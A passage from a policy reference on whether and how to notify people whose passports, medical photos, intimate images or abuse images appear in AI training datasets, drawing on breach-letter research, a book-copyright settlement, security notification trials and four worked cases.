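| Clinical photograph | Ask the clinic how it got out; complain to a regulator; claim damages if the clinic was at fault |
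| Non-consensual intimate image | Request removal from platforms; go to the police; plan for safety if a partner or landlord may have made it |
| CSAM | Claim damages or restitution where there is a defendant; ask the police about threats to their safety |

None of these steps requires a developer to change its model. A thief who wants a passport number will read it off the scan on the website or in a downloaded copy rather than try to extract it from an image generator. Once the owner replaces the passport, those copies are much less useful to a thief. Nobody can undo the model's training on the scan, but for most people this is the least dangerous part of the exposure, because a model is unlikely to reproduce a picture that appeared only once or twice in its training set.

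Waiting for a complete remedy would also waste time, and legal claims can expire in the meantime. A parent who hears about a photograph this year can keep it out of copies made next year. Developers can still leave it out of models they have not yet trained, but only if someone reports it.

Clarifai's deletion shows that a remedy can come years after the harm. It supports publicity more than individual letters, since the deletion followed a newspaper article and a regulator's investigation, and the users did not have to do anything.

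The argument against notifying someone is strongest in cases like that of a survivor whose image matched a dead link in LAION-5B and who has no one to sue. If she has already said whether she wants such notices, her preference should decide.

Developers are in a weak position to argue that, because an open model cannot be taken back, they need not tell the people whose pictures they used. They chose to release the model that way, and accepting the argument would mean that developers owe people less when they make the harm more permanent.

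## What do breach letters and other mass notices show?

Organizations have long given large numbers of people bad news about their data or their health. Companies write to customers after a hack, hospitals to patients after a cleaning failure, and security researchers to strangers whose websites have a flaw. Most of these senders have a list of addresses or can compile one, but an auditor of a training set usually has no such list and no way to compile it.

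### Breach letters

US laws require companies to notify people of data breaches, and in 2019 Yixin Zou and colleagues at the University of Michigan analysed 161 of the resulting letters. A readability formula rated 97% of them as difficult or fairly difficult to read. About 70% hedged on whether the breach had affected the reader, and 40% stressed that the company had no evidence of misuse. Many buried the useful advice in long paragraphs and did not say which step to take first.

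Many people don't know about the breaches that involve them. In a 2021 study, Mayer, Zou and others looked up the email addresses of 413 people on Have I Been Pwned, a website that lists known breaches. The participants had been unaware of 74% of the breaches the researchers showed them. Some of the breached companies may never have sent letters, so the figure doesn't show how many letters went unread.

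People who know about a breach often don't act on it. Sruti Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) examined real password records from 249 volunteers, 63 of whom had accounts on sites that had announced a breach. Of the 63, a third changed their password, and only 13% did so within three months. By contrast, in a 2016 RAND survey of about 2,000 American adults, 62% of those who remembered a breach notice said they had accepted free credit monitoring. Survey respondents may overstate what they did, but credit monitoring also takes little effort because someone else does the work.

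Better wording helps a little. In a 2024 experiment with 1,386 people, Zou and colleagues found that a message that both warned of the consequences and explained how to change the password led slightly more people to change it. Breach laws still seem to do some good overall. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated in 2011 that the laws had reduced identity theft by about 6%.

There is little direct evidence that repeated breach letters teach people to ignore them, though it is plausible. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) tested a related message, the email that tells account holders about a new login. Of 229 participants, 181 remembered the email, and about 90% of those had read or skimmed it. Hardly anyone mentioned being tired of such messages. Participants had more trouble working out what had caused the email, especially when the login was not their own.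 But login emails are shorter and more routine than breach letters, and responses to a single message don't show how people would respond after receiving many.

Fraudsters copy notices, and even the sender can mistake a copy for the original. After hackers took the records of more than 140 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, the company set up a separate website where people could enter part of their social security number to check whether they were affected. A software engineer built a copy at a similar address to show how easy this was, and Equifax's Twitter account sent people to the copy several times.

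### Half a million notices about books

The closest thing yet to a mass direct notice about AI training material went to authors and publishers. In 2025 Anthropic, maker of the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by copyright owners whose books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the settlement administrator collected contact details from more than 170 publishers, authors' organizations, the Copyright Office, book-number records and web searches. It sent notices to 594,945 possible claimants, and those sent to 506,194 of them were not returned as undeliverable.

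By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the 482,460 works listed in the Anthropic settlement. The usual claims rate in class actions is around 10%, according to the *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) from the Authors Guild, a US writers' organization. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog about AI lawsuits, quotes a legal handbook that describes even a 3% rate as not unusual in consumer cases.

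Each work was worth about $3,000, which must explain much of the difference. One claim was enough for a work, even if its author had never seen the notice, so 91.3% is not the share of authors who responded. Reminders and the deadline probably helped too, since the lawyers had reported a rate of only 54% in papers filed 11 days before claims closed. The administrator estimated its expenses at about $15 million, or roughly $25 for each person or company it wrote to, though that also pays for handling the claims.

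The notice in the Anthropic copyright settlement had some of the faults of breach letters. In *Judge Alsup Third Order on Status Report re Class Notice* (2025), the judge objected that a summary "misleadingly suggests" that the settlement would run its course without anyone opting out. Opting out would have preserved an owner's right to sue separately. Scammers also set up look-alike web addresses, according to the Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026). The Guild told members to trust only emails from one address and gave a phone number for checking.

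Owners could also look up their books online by author, title, publisher or book number, according to Penguin Random House's *Bartz v. Anthropic Copyright Settlement FAQ for Authors* (2026). A public list of books does little harm because the author's name is already on the cover, but a similar list of people whose résumés or clinical photographs are in CommonPool would expose them again.

### Strangers who write to website owners

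Breach letters come from companies that hold the reader's data, but an auditor writes as a stranger, as do security researchers who scan the web for faulty sites and notify the owners. These researchers can measure the effect of their messages because they can scan again later to see who has fixed the fault, and they usually leave some owners unnotified for comparison.

Two trials published in 2016 had discouraging results. Ben Stock and colleagues sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites, and only 2,064 of them, or 5.8%, reached anyone. About 40% of the reports that owners read led to a fix, but nearly three-quarters of the sites were still vulnerable a month later. Frank Li and colleagues wrote to network operators about several kinds of flaw. With their most effective method, a detailed message sent directly to the operator, only about 11% more operators acted than in the group that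 received no message.

Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, collected addresses by hand. German law requires nearly all website owners to publish their contact details, and copying them took about 75 seconds a site. The team studied 4,754 German sites that used Google's visitor-tracking service in a way that broke EU data protection law, varying the channel, sender and wording of the notices. Among owners who received letters from a university law group presenting the fault as a legal problem, 76.3% fixed it. Among those who received emails from computer scientists presenting it as a privacy problem, 33.9% did, compared with 9.2% of owners who received nothing.

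Those two groups differed in channel, sender and wording, so the gap does not show how much each one mattered. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), a trial with 1,359 German website operators, gives clearer evidence on the channel. Letters raised the share of fixes by up to 25 percentage points over emails. A fuller explanation of the danger sometimes made people less likely to act, perhaps because the detail made the problem sound less urgent. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) reports one trial in which the sender made a considerable difference and others in which it made little.

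Fairly ordinary problems kept owners from acting on the messages. According to Maass and colleagues' review of earlier trials, more than half the emails bounced in some cases, spam filters caught others, and many recipients took an unexpected email for a scam. Some checked with the sender before doing anything. In Maass and colleagues' own survey, 19.5% of owners had not known that their site used the tracking service.

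These rates probably overstate how often a data subject would act on a letter about a training set. The website owners were responsible for the fault, could fix it themselves, and in some cases had just read that they could face a fine. The person in a picture has done nothing wrong and often can't remove it. Hosts are more like the website owners, so a letter that points to a legal problem may work well on them. It may even lead them to remove lawful material. Maass and colleagues point out that websites often block such material after copyright notices because they fear the consequences of refusing.

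Few people reply to mass notices, even when they act on them. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024), researchers sent about 1,900 notices to businesses in online advertising. Recipients opened 79.5% of them and sent 215 replies, but 147 of the replies appeared to be templates. That leaves 68 real answers from about 1,500 opened notices, or about 4.5%. At that rate, seven emails would get no answer about 72% of the time. It is therefore unsurprising that Keyes and Austin got no replies to their seven emails to people in the transgender dataset, and the lack of replies does not show that the recipients minded.

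An auditor who writes to résumé owners could measure the effect without relying on replies. After a month, the auditor could compare the share of their pictures that had disappeared with the share among owners scheduled to be notified later.

### Telling patients about a small risk

Hospitals sometimes discover that they reused equipment without cleaning it properly and may have exposed thousands of patients to HIV or hepatitis, though the risk to each is usually very low. In 2010 the bioethicist Denise Dudzinski and colleagues argued in the New England Journal of Medicine that hospitals should normally tell all of these patients, even when harm is extremely unlikely, and should have to justify any decision not to. They accepted that simply weighing harms against benefits might favour silence, since a letter could worry thousands of people and help hardly anyone. But they held that a hospital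 also has a duty to be open about its mistakes and to put right any harm they caused, and that this duty outweighs the risk to its reputation.

Similarly, the US veterans' health service must notify patients of large-scale adverse events, according to *Evaluating the implementation of a national disclosure policy for large-scale adverse events*, partly to keep their trust and partly so that each patient can take any necessary action. In 2009 the service wrote to more than 10,000 veterans whose endoscopies might have involved badly cleaned equipment. Some of those tested had HIV or hepatitis, but they might have been infected before the procedure.

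When a surgeon was found to have HIV, British hospitals used to write to every patient on whom that surgeon had performed certain operations. In 2001 the health department dropped this rule because the risk was so low and the letters caused so much anxiety. By 2003, hospitals had tested about 7,000 patients in such exercises and found none who had caught the virus from the surgeon. This is the strongest support for the objection that mass notices alarm many people for the sake of a few, since apparently none of these patients had been infected by their surgeon.

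Dudzinski's argument applies more strongly to curators and developers than to auditors, who did not make the mistake. The patients could also find out from a blood test whether they had been harmed, and people in a training set have no similar test. But the hospitals' letters concerned harm that had probably not happened. If a passport scan is in a public dataset, the exposure has already happened and only its misuse is uncertain, so the British reason for silence does not apply.

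Dataset auditors may also recognise doctors' reluctance to tell patients about mistakes. *Promoting quality improvement*, a paper on whether to tell patients what a clinical audit found, notes that people often see disclosure as risky and unrewarding. It cites research showing that the medical profession came to favour doctors telling one another about mistakes so that they could learn from them, but never agreed that patients should hear about them too. Dataset auditors have done much the same by telling clearinghouses, curators and one another. *The views and experiences of patients and health‐care professionals*, a review of research on disclosure, reports that silence can lead to more lawsuits, so it is risky for hospitals too.

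### Lookup tools

A lookup tool needs no address list. The best-known example is Have I Been Pwned, which the Australian security specialist Troy Hunt has run since 2013. Anyone can type in an email address and see which breaches it appears in.

Have I Been Pwned's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists 87 breaches as sensitive, including those of adult and dating sites. Only someone who can receive email at an address can see whether it appears in one of these breaches. The service also sends alerts only to the address concerned, so nobody can sign up to monitor another person.

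Hunt made this rule in 2015, before the data from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, became public. In *Who Decides Who Doesn't Deserve Privacy*, Hunt (2026) recalls that churches went through the data and contacted their members' spouses, and that a radio station invited listeners to call in and check on their partners. Some people in the data had joined while single or to catch a cheating partner, and others had never joined, because someone else had used their address. Hunt writes that people died as a result of the breach.

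A training set can mislead in the same way. A clinical photo may suggest an illness that the person never had, and an image on a pornographic website may show someone who never posed for pornography. The rule on sensitive breaches would therefore suit training sets very well, but it relies on sending a confirmation message to an email address, which isn't possible when all there is to go on is a face.

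The tools built for training sets have no such protection, and some of them have stopped working.

| Tool | What people search with | Who can see a result | Condition in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have I Been Pwned | Email address or username | Anyone, except for sensitive breaches | Running |
| exposing.ai | Flickr username, photo address or tag | Anyone | Website online |
| Have I Been Trained | Words or a photograph | Anyone | Under maintenance, according to one catalogue |
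| LAION's search site | Words | Anyone | Offline, though people can still run the code themselves |

The entry for Have I Been Trained is based on *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, from the independent catalogue datalicenses.pages.dev. Have I Been Trained may have reopened since.

exposing.ai was originally meant to search by face. Its *FAQ* explains that this never worked well enough, since most of the pictures were many years old, the software was less accurate for women and people with darker skin, and even a good system can only offer people who look similar. The site now accepts tags as well as Flickr usernames, so a guest at a conference could search for the event's tag. But the site loads each picture from Flickr and shows nothing if the owner has since deleted or hidden it, even though copies of the dataset still contain it. Someone who finds nothing could easily conclude that they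 were never included.

Web addresses cause a similar problem for any tool that searches lists of links. *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*, by Spawning, the company behind Have I Been Trained, points out that an address that once led to one picture can later lead to a completely different one. A person whose passport was once at an address may open the link today and see an unrelated picture.

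Hong and colleagues object that people must suspect something before they search LAION's tool, and this is true of all such tools. Have I Been Pwned partly solves the problem with alerts, so someone who signs up once hears about later breaches without having to search again. It also benefits from news coverage of large breaches and from people knowing which companies they have dealt with, whereas hardly anyone knows that Common Crawl has collected their data.

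These tools also can't verify who is searching, so someone can enter a former partner's name as easily as their own. Face search is worse because it also works on strangers. Someone could photograph a woman on a train and upload the picture before she gets off. In *Have I Been Trained?*, Werdmuller (2022) describes uploading a photograph of his face and getting pictures of his friends as well. PimEyes, a commercial face-search engine, calls itself "available for everyone" and promises results in less than five seconds (*Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*).

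A tool could ask users to prove that a face is theirs, for example with a live video, but it would then be collecting faces from people who came to it because they were worried about their privacy. Bada (2026) reports in *9 millions de photos exposées* that a face-search service promised "private and secure" searches but kept nine million photographs in storage without a password, at an address that appeared in the website's code. Silverman (2025) surveyed such services in *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more*, and some would not reveal who owned them.

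An email check proves only that someone can open the inbox, which a controlling husband may also be able to do.

### What could replace an address list?

The administrator of the book settlement could find authors because books have registered numbers, publishers and copyright records. LAION-5B has nothing similar. Spawning notes that the dataset doesn't record the web page on which a picture appeared, so even the school or clinic that posted the picture may be hard to identify if the file is on a general storage server.

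Of the 168 résumés that Hong and colleagues matched to real people, 112 gave a physical address, so an auditor could send those people the kind of letter that worked best in the German trials. Copying the addresses would take about two and a half hours at 75 seconds each. At the same speed, going through the estimated 168,000 such images in the whole set would take 3,500 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. A large developer could easily afford that and the postage, but someone would first have to search all 12.8 billion entries for résumés, and many of the addresses would be out of date.

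Have I Been Pwned could reach some of the others. It already includes data that did not come from a hack, such as marketing lists that circulate without people's knowledge. An auditor could extract the email addresses from the résumés and offer them to the service, which would alert only the owners who had signed up. Nobody appears to have tried this, and text-reading software would miss some addresses.

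Intermediaries can forward messages to people whose addresses the finder doesn't have. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) reports that national cybersecurity teams could not cope with large batches of warnings, but that domain-name companies and cloud providers have alerted customers through their own messaging systems. A photo-sharing site could do the same for accounts that posted pictures in a training set, though the messages would reach only the uploaders.

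None of these methods reaches a patient whose unlabelled photograph came from an unknown website. If a watermark or file name identifies the clinic, the auditor can at least make a public announcement about it, as a hospital might for patients it cannot trace. Former patients could then ask the clinic about their pictures. But the announcement would also tell strangers where to look, so the pictures would have to come down first.

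## Who should tell, and what should the notice say?

The auditor, the curator, the developer, the host, a clearinghouse, or a public authority such as the police or a privacy regulator could notify the person. A good sender already knows who the person is and learned it lawfully. It can support someone who takes the news badly, has nothing to gain from that person's silence or reaction, and can pay for the work.

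### Comparing the possible senders

| Possible sender | Knows who the person is | Can support the person | Conflict of interest | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | If the document or caption names them | Seldom | Wants to publish, and may want a quotable reaction | A grant or donations, often spent by the time of the find |
| Curator | If the caption names them | Seldom | A notice may bring complaints or claims | Often little |
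| Developer | If the document or caption names them | Could hire specialists | As for the curator, with more to lose | Plenty, at the largest companies |
| Host | Often knows the uploader | Seldom | May be at fault for publishing the picture | Varies |
| Clearinghouse | Knows some identified victims of child sexual abuse | Yes, for those victims | Small | Grants and donations |
| Public authority | Can often trace people lawfully | Police victim specialists can; most regulators cannot | Small, unless a public body leaked the data | Public funds, with competing demands |

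No candidate for sending the notices meets every requirement. The companies that could afford to write to everyone are also the most likely to be sued, which gives them a reason to word the notice so that few people complain. Clearinghouses have the skill and independence, but their work doesn't cover résumés or passports.

Several bodies can share the work. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite three face and person-recognition datasets. They recommend separating blame from responsibility, because a body that did not cause a harm may still be well placed to reduce it. For notices, that would mean the auditor reports the find and hands over the record, a body that already knows the person writes to them, and developers pay without controlling the wording. The book settlement worked roughly this way, with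 an administrator sending notices that Anthropic paid for.

Charging developers for each find would penalize companies that scan their training data and report what they find, as Amazon does, while a company that never scans would owe nothing. A fee based on a developer's size would avoid this, but it would need a law or an industry agreement, and neither exists. Until one does, an auditor with a name and an address may be the only one available to send the notice.

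Current guidance does not make anyone responsible for notifying people. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced CommonPool, reports in answer to a standard documentation question that the curators did not notify the people concerned. It refers removal requests to LAION's form. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), by the child-safety group Thorn and AI companies including Stability AI and Hugging Face, advises developers to detect CSAM in their training data, remove it, report it and tell the dataset's curators. It does not mention telling the child or the family, or ask the clearinghouse or the police to do so.

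Sometimes the curator can no longer be reached. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that government agencies, industry bodies or public-interest groups should be able to retire an abandoned benchmark, a dataset that researchers use to compare models. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that sites that distribute datasets list a responsible contact for each one. An auditor who found a passport, or a person who found their own picture, could then report it to that contact.

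### Confirm, report, remove, notify, publish

Computer security has a well-tested procedure for handling dangerous discoveries, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker repairs it, and the researcher publishes after a set period. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has traditionally allowed 45 days, and Google's Project Zero has allowed 90. The delay gives the maker time to protect users before criminals learn of the flaw, and the deadline stops the maker from suppressing the report.

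A similar order suits training sets, with an extra step for the person affected:

1. **Confirm.** The finder checks the item, or leaves that to a clearinghouse if it may be CSAM, and saves the web address, the date and a code for the file.
2. **Report.** Suspected CSAM goes to a clearinghouse or the police. For other finds, the finder contacts the host, the curator and any organization whose files seem to have leaked.
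3. **Remove.** The host saves whatever the police may need and deletes the picture. The curator withdraws the link or the whole set.
4. **Notify.** The chosen sender contacts the person, or the person's guardian.
5. **Publish.** The auditor describes the findings without giving anyone a way to locate the material.

Removal comes before notification because someone who learns that a private picture is online will probably search for it, and so may anyone they tell. Notification comes before publication so that the person hears the news from someone who can answer questions.

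*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that recipients rarely pass reports on, so the finder has to contact each affected party separately. Only one of the 12 forms, the AI Incident Database's, included guidance on CSAM. FLARE-AI's own form asks about CSAM at the start and directs anyone who answers yes to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. It can send other reports to developers, security agencies and incident databases at once, but not to the people whom a flaw affects.

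A curator should be notified early but doesn't need to know which links are bad. An auditor or clearinghouse can ask the curator to take the whole dataset offline and leave the matching to people who may lawfully do it. LAION could have withdrawn LAION-5B on that basis before journalists contacted it.

Some proposals for retiring datasets would announce the withdrawal before removing the data. Luccioni and Corry (2021), in *A Framework for Dataset Deprecation*, propose a standard report giving the reasons for withdrawing a dataset, a plan, an appeal process and a timeline, along with rules for later access and for research papers. In their example, a laboratory announces the withdrawal of FaceFeels, an invented set of six million scraped faces, and removes it 30 days later. The delay gives researchers time to adjust, but if the set contained passports, it would also give thieves time to copy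 them. Luccioni and Corry note that the timing and detail of an announcement may have to change when disclosure could cause more harm, as in computer security.

In the FaceFeels example, the laboratory emails everyone who downloaded the dataset, allows them to appeal, and asks another site to delete its copy. The example includes no message to the people whose faces are in the dataset, although growing concern about their lack of consent is one reason for withdrawing it.

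Some discoveries should be reported in a different order. A thief can use a valid passport or payment card immediately, so the finder should write to the owner and ask for removal on the same day. If a picture suggests that someone is in danger, the finder should tell the police before the host, because a deletion could alert the person who posted it and destroy the evidence. US law requires online service providers to preserve for a year what they report to NCMEC. Hosts elsewhere may need a police request before they keep anything.

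### When should the auditor publish?

Hong and colleagues considered whether their CommonPool audit might help someone repeat their searches. They reasoned that other people had already downloaded the set's web addresses over two million times. The links were indeed already accessible, but having billions of links is different from knowing that some lead to passports and how to find them. Their precautions were better than this argument, since they checked that searching for the paper's reworded captions, on the web or in the dataset, did not lead back to the originals.

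Publication is still necessary, because private messages cannot reach people who hold unrecorded copies. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M, a face-recognition dataset, and DukeMTMC, a person-recognition dataset, withdrew them in April 2019 without clearly telling researchers to stop using them. Peng and colleagues examined about a fifth of the papers citing each dataset or its derivatives. In papers from 2020 alone, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or datasets and models derived from it, and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives. The MS-Celeb-1M website contained only filler text, so neither researchers nor people whose faces were in the dataset could learn anything from it.

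A better page would replace the dataset at its permanent address. It would give the reason for the withdrawal, ask anyone with a copy to delete it, and tell people who think they may be pictured whom to contact. *Benchmark Data Repositories* suggests keeping a withdrawal report at that address, as do Luccioni and Corry, though both proposals are aimed at researchers.

The auditor should set a publication date at the start, and 90 days seems reasonable for most finds. A fixed date matters most when a curator or host does nothing, but it is less useful here than in computer security. Users who read about a software flaw can stop using the program until it is fixed, but someone whose intimate picture is still online can do little, and publicity may bring it more viewers. If the pictures are still available on that date, the auditor can publish the totals and the failure to act but withhold the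 dataset's name and the search method. Suspected CSAM doesn't need a publication deadline, since clearinghouses and the police can press the host directly. In the NudeNet case, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced its findings only after the identified images were no longer on the download site.

The date also should not depend on reaching everyone, because many people can never be reached, and waiting for them would leave the public and regulators uninformed.

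### What the notice should contain

The following invented letter concerns a passport scan. The sender would fill in the square brackets.

> In April, researchers at [university] found a scan of a passport in a public collection of web pictures that companies can use to train AI. The name and address in the picture match yours. The researchers believe the passport is genuine, but they cannot be certain that it belongs to you. The website that showed the scan deleted it on 3 May. Other people may have copied it before then, and nobody can delete those copies. If the passport is still valid, you can ask the passport office how to replace it. You can also ask your bank to watch for fraud, and [national identity-theft service] offers free advice on [number]. To check that this letter is genuine, you can look up the university's main telephone number yourself and ask for [office]. The office will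 not ask you for money or for a copy of any document, and it will not contact you again about this unless you ask it to.

The first paragraph of the letter describes what was found and how sure the sender is about it. It also explains why the sender believes the reader is the right person, so that the reader can check. A phrase such as "you may be affected" would leave them guessing. The letter leaves out the passport number, the website and the name of the dataset because a new tenant might open it. If the passport's owner calls, the office can ask for a detail from the scan, such as the year of issue, before saying more.

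The second paragraph distinguishes what has been removed from what can't be undone. It mentions removal only from the website because, in this example, the curator has not yet removed its link. Leaving out the remaining copies would falsely reassure the recipient. A letter about a passport need not discuss trained models, but a notice about a widely reposted picture should say that a model may have stored it and that the developer may be unable to remove it.

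The notice should give the most urgent step first. The sender should offer help that suits the data found, so a notice about a passport should not list rape crisis centres. For families of exploited children, the FBI recommends NCMEC's Team HOPE, whose volunteers have had similar experiences themselves or with a family member.

The promise not to write again is hard to keep. The sender has to store the person's name to avoid contacting them again. CommonPool and LAION-5B overlap, so other auditors may also find the same picture and send their own notices. A shared record of who has already had a notice would prevent this, but the record would itself be sensitive. An independent administrator could hold names and choices without holding any pictures, as the FBI's register does.

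An auditor who wants to study how recipients react should ask an ethics board first. The letter should not include a survey or ask for an interview, or recipients may feel that help depends on taking part.

### Reaching people safely

A letter works well for telling someone that their passport was found in a training set, but badly for anything they may have hidden from the people they live with. A partner may open the post, share the email account or see a subject line on a locked phone. Domestic abuse services often start a call by asking whether it is safe to talk, and avoid leaving messages that reveal why they called. Senders of notices about intimate or medical data should do the same, and should use plain envelopes that don't name a clinic or victim service.

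A vague message is safer if someone else reads it, but it looks more like a scam. This is less of a problem for organizations that already contact the person. A text asking a patient to ring the clinic looks routine, but a similar text from an unknown university would look strange. The FBI's reports to investigators include each victim's preferred method of contact, according to the *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Efforts to Notify Victims*, so victims can ask officials not to use a shared address.

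Parents should normally hear about pictures of their young children, ideally from the school or club that posted them. If a picture suggests abuse, the abuser may be a parent, so an auditor should never write to the child's home about it and should leave the contact to police who know which adult is safe.

Notifying teenagers requires deciding whether and how to involve their parents. The student whose sexual orientation appears in a CommonPool caption may never have told their parents, so a letter to the family could do more damage than the dataset. The news site that interviewed the student could contact them directly. A teenager in an intimate image may also fear their parents' reaction, and a police specialist can help decide how to involve the parents.

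The GDPR does not protect the dead, although EU countries can make their own rules. Relatives may still need to know, because fraudsters use dead people's identities and a clinical photograph may reveal a condition that runs in the family. A finder should look for a death notice before writing, address any letter about a passport to the executor or next of kin, and let the clinic contact the family about medical pictures. If an intimate image shows someone who has died, getting it removed is usually kinder than telling the family, unless the police need their help or the picture is already circulating among people they know.

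### Four cases

No law or guideline settles the following cases, which are invented. The decisions and the reasoning are this reference's own.

#### A passport scan with an address

If an auditor finds a scan of a valid passport with the owner's address visible in the same picture, the auditor should post a letter like the one above within a week, and ask the host and the curator to act on the same day. The letter lets the owner prevent fraud, doesn't require the auditor to search for anyone, is unlikely to revive an old trauma, and costs little to send.

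The government that issued the passport looks like a better sender than the auditor, except when the holder has fled that government. It knows the holder, may have a newer address, can cancel the document and has staff to answer questions, so it does better on every test in the table. But an auditor cannot tell from a scan which holders have fled, and sending their government a current address could put them in danger.

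The auditor should therefore notify the passport holder first. If the letter is returned or goes unanswered for a month, the auditor can give the passport office only the passport number, without disclosing where the holder lives. This still carries some risk, since a hostile government could cancel the passport of someone stranded abroad. The auditor should skip this step if the address is in another country or anything else suggests that the holder is a refugee.

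#### A medical photograph of a recognisable adult

If an auditor finds a clinical photograph that shows a patient's whole face and has a watermark naming the clinic, the auditor should report it to the host and the clinic. The clinic should tell the patient, because it knows the patient, can explain the photograph and can call without arousing suspicion. Because the clinic may be at fault, the auditor should also send the report to the privacy regulator. After the legal deadline has passed, the auditor should ask the clinic and the regulator to confirm that someone has dealt with it, which doesn't require knowing the patient's name.

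If a picture has no watermark or other clue to its source, the auditor should get it removed and publish a general notice, but should not run a face search.

That second decision is uncomfortable because strangers can run the same search even if the auditor holds back, which leaves the patient the least likely to know. A warning could help a great deal if the patient had a stigmatised condition and a public career.

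The decision still seems right for a private auditor, because every search gives a medical picture to a company and may return a lookalike's name. A regulator or police force with a legal basis and a secure system would be in a different position. If several pictures seem to come from one unknown clinic, the auditor should ask such an authority to find it.

#### An apparently non-consensual intimate image of an unknown adult

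An auditor may find a picture in a scraped set that appears to come from a hidden camera in a changing room and shows an unnamed woman who looks adult. The auditor should stop looking at it, save the web address and the date, and report the address to the police and then the host. If she might be under 18, the report should go to a clearinghouse instead. The host can ask the uploader for proof of consent, as some adult sites already do. The auditor should not try to identify or contact the woman. A published audit can say that the set contained such images and list services that help victims.

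The case against this decision is serious. The man who filmed her may still have access to her, as Gisèle Pelicot's husband did until the police told her about the films. Police receive many reports about online images and may not act on this one, which would leave the woman in danger even though the auditor had followed every step.

The auditor can reduce that risk without searching for her. The report to the police should describe any clue to the location, such as a sign or a gym's logo, and any sign that she was asleep or drugged. The auditor should not contact the gym directly, because the person who hid the camera may work there. If the police do not respond within a few weeks, the auditor should take the report to a victim service that can press them to act.

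Some women will never be told under this rule. The alternative is for untrained researchers to investigate strangers' sexual victimization and sometimes deliver the news when they are wrong about the person or the picture. More urgent evidence, such as a caption with a woman's name and a threat, would change the decision, and the auditor would pass her name to the police at once and insist on an answer.

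#### A hash match to an identified survivor who has stated a preference

A file in a training set matches an image of a survivor whom the police identified years ago. She is now an adult and has told the FBI whether she wants to hear about new cases. The developer or auditor should report the match to NCMEC and should never learn her name. NCMEC should pass the report to the office that holds her preference, and that office should do as she asked.

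If she asked for every notice, she should receive one message about the dataset, no matter how many links matched. Her form may not have mentioned training sets, but someone who wants to hear about every stranger who had the images would probably want to hear about this too. The message should ask whether she wants more notices like it. If she refused all notices, nobody should send her this one.

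But her refusal may be out of date. She may have ticked the box at 18, before anyone trained image generators on scraped pictures and before she could have known what a notice might be worth. Respecting her choice could cost her money that she needs. Lawsuits against AI companies have deadlines. According to *One-Time Payment for Eligible Victims of Federal Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenses*, a federal court can also order a payment of up to $35,000, adjusted for inflation, from a reserve for eligible victims. A match in a dataset would probably not qualify her without a prosecution, but an earlier case that nobody told her about might.

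The office should still respect a survivor's refusal to be notified. She has no control if officials can override her refusal whenever they think the news is important enough. The FBI already lets adult victims name someone else to receive notices, and every survivor who declines them should be offered the same option. A lawyer or friend could then watch for deadlines and decide what to pass on. General publicity about payments and lawsuits can also reach her without revealing that her own images have turned up again.

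If the caption beside the image gives her current name or town, the police should still warn her about that exposure, because her refusal of news about circulating images did not cover immediate threats to her safety, such as someone who may come to her door. The officer can warn her without describing the image or the dataset unless she asks.

Many survivors have no preference on file with the FBI. In September 2020, NCMEC's records covered 19,163 identified child victims, 10,470 of them from cases outside the main federal agencies, mostly state and local cases. Of the 2,028 victims in the most widely traded series, 803 came from foreign cases. For a survivor in Germany or Australia, NCMEC would have to go through the police force that identified her, which may never have asked what she wants to be told. That force should ask her in general terms, and nobody should tell her about this match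 until she has answered.
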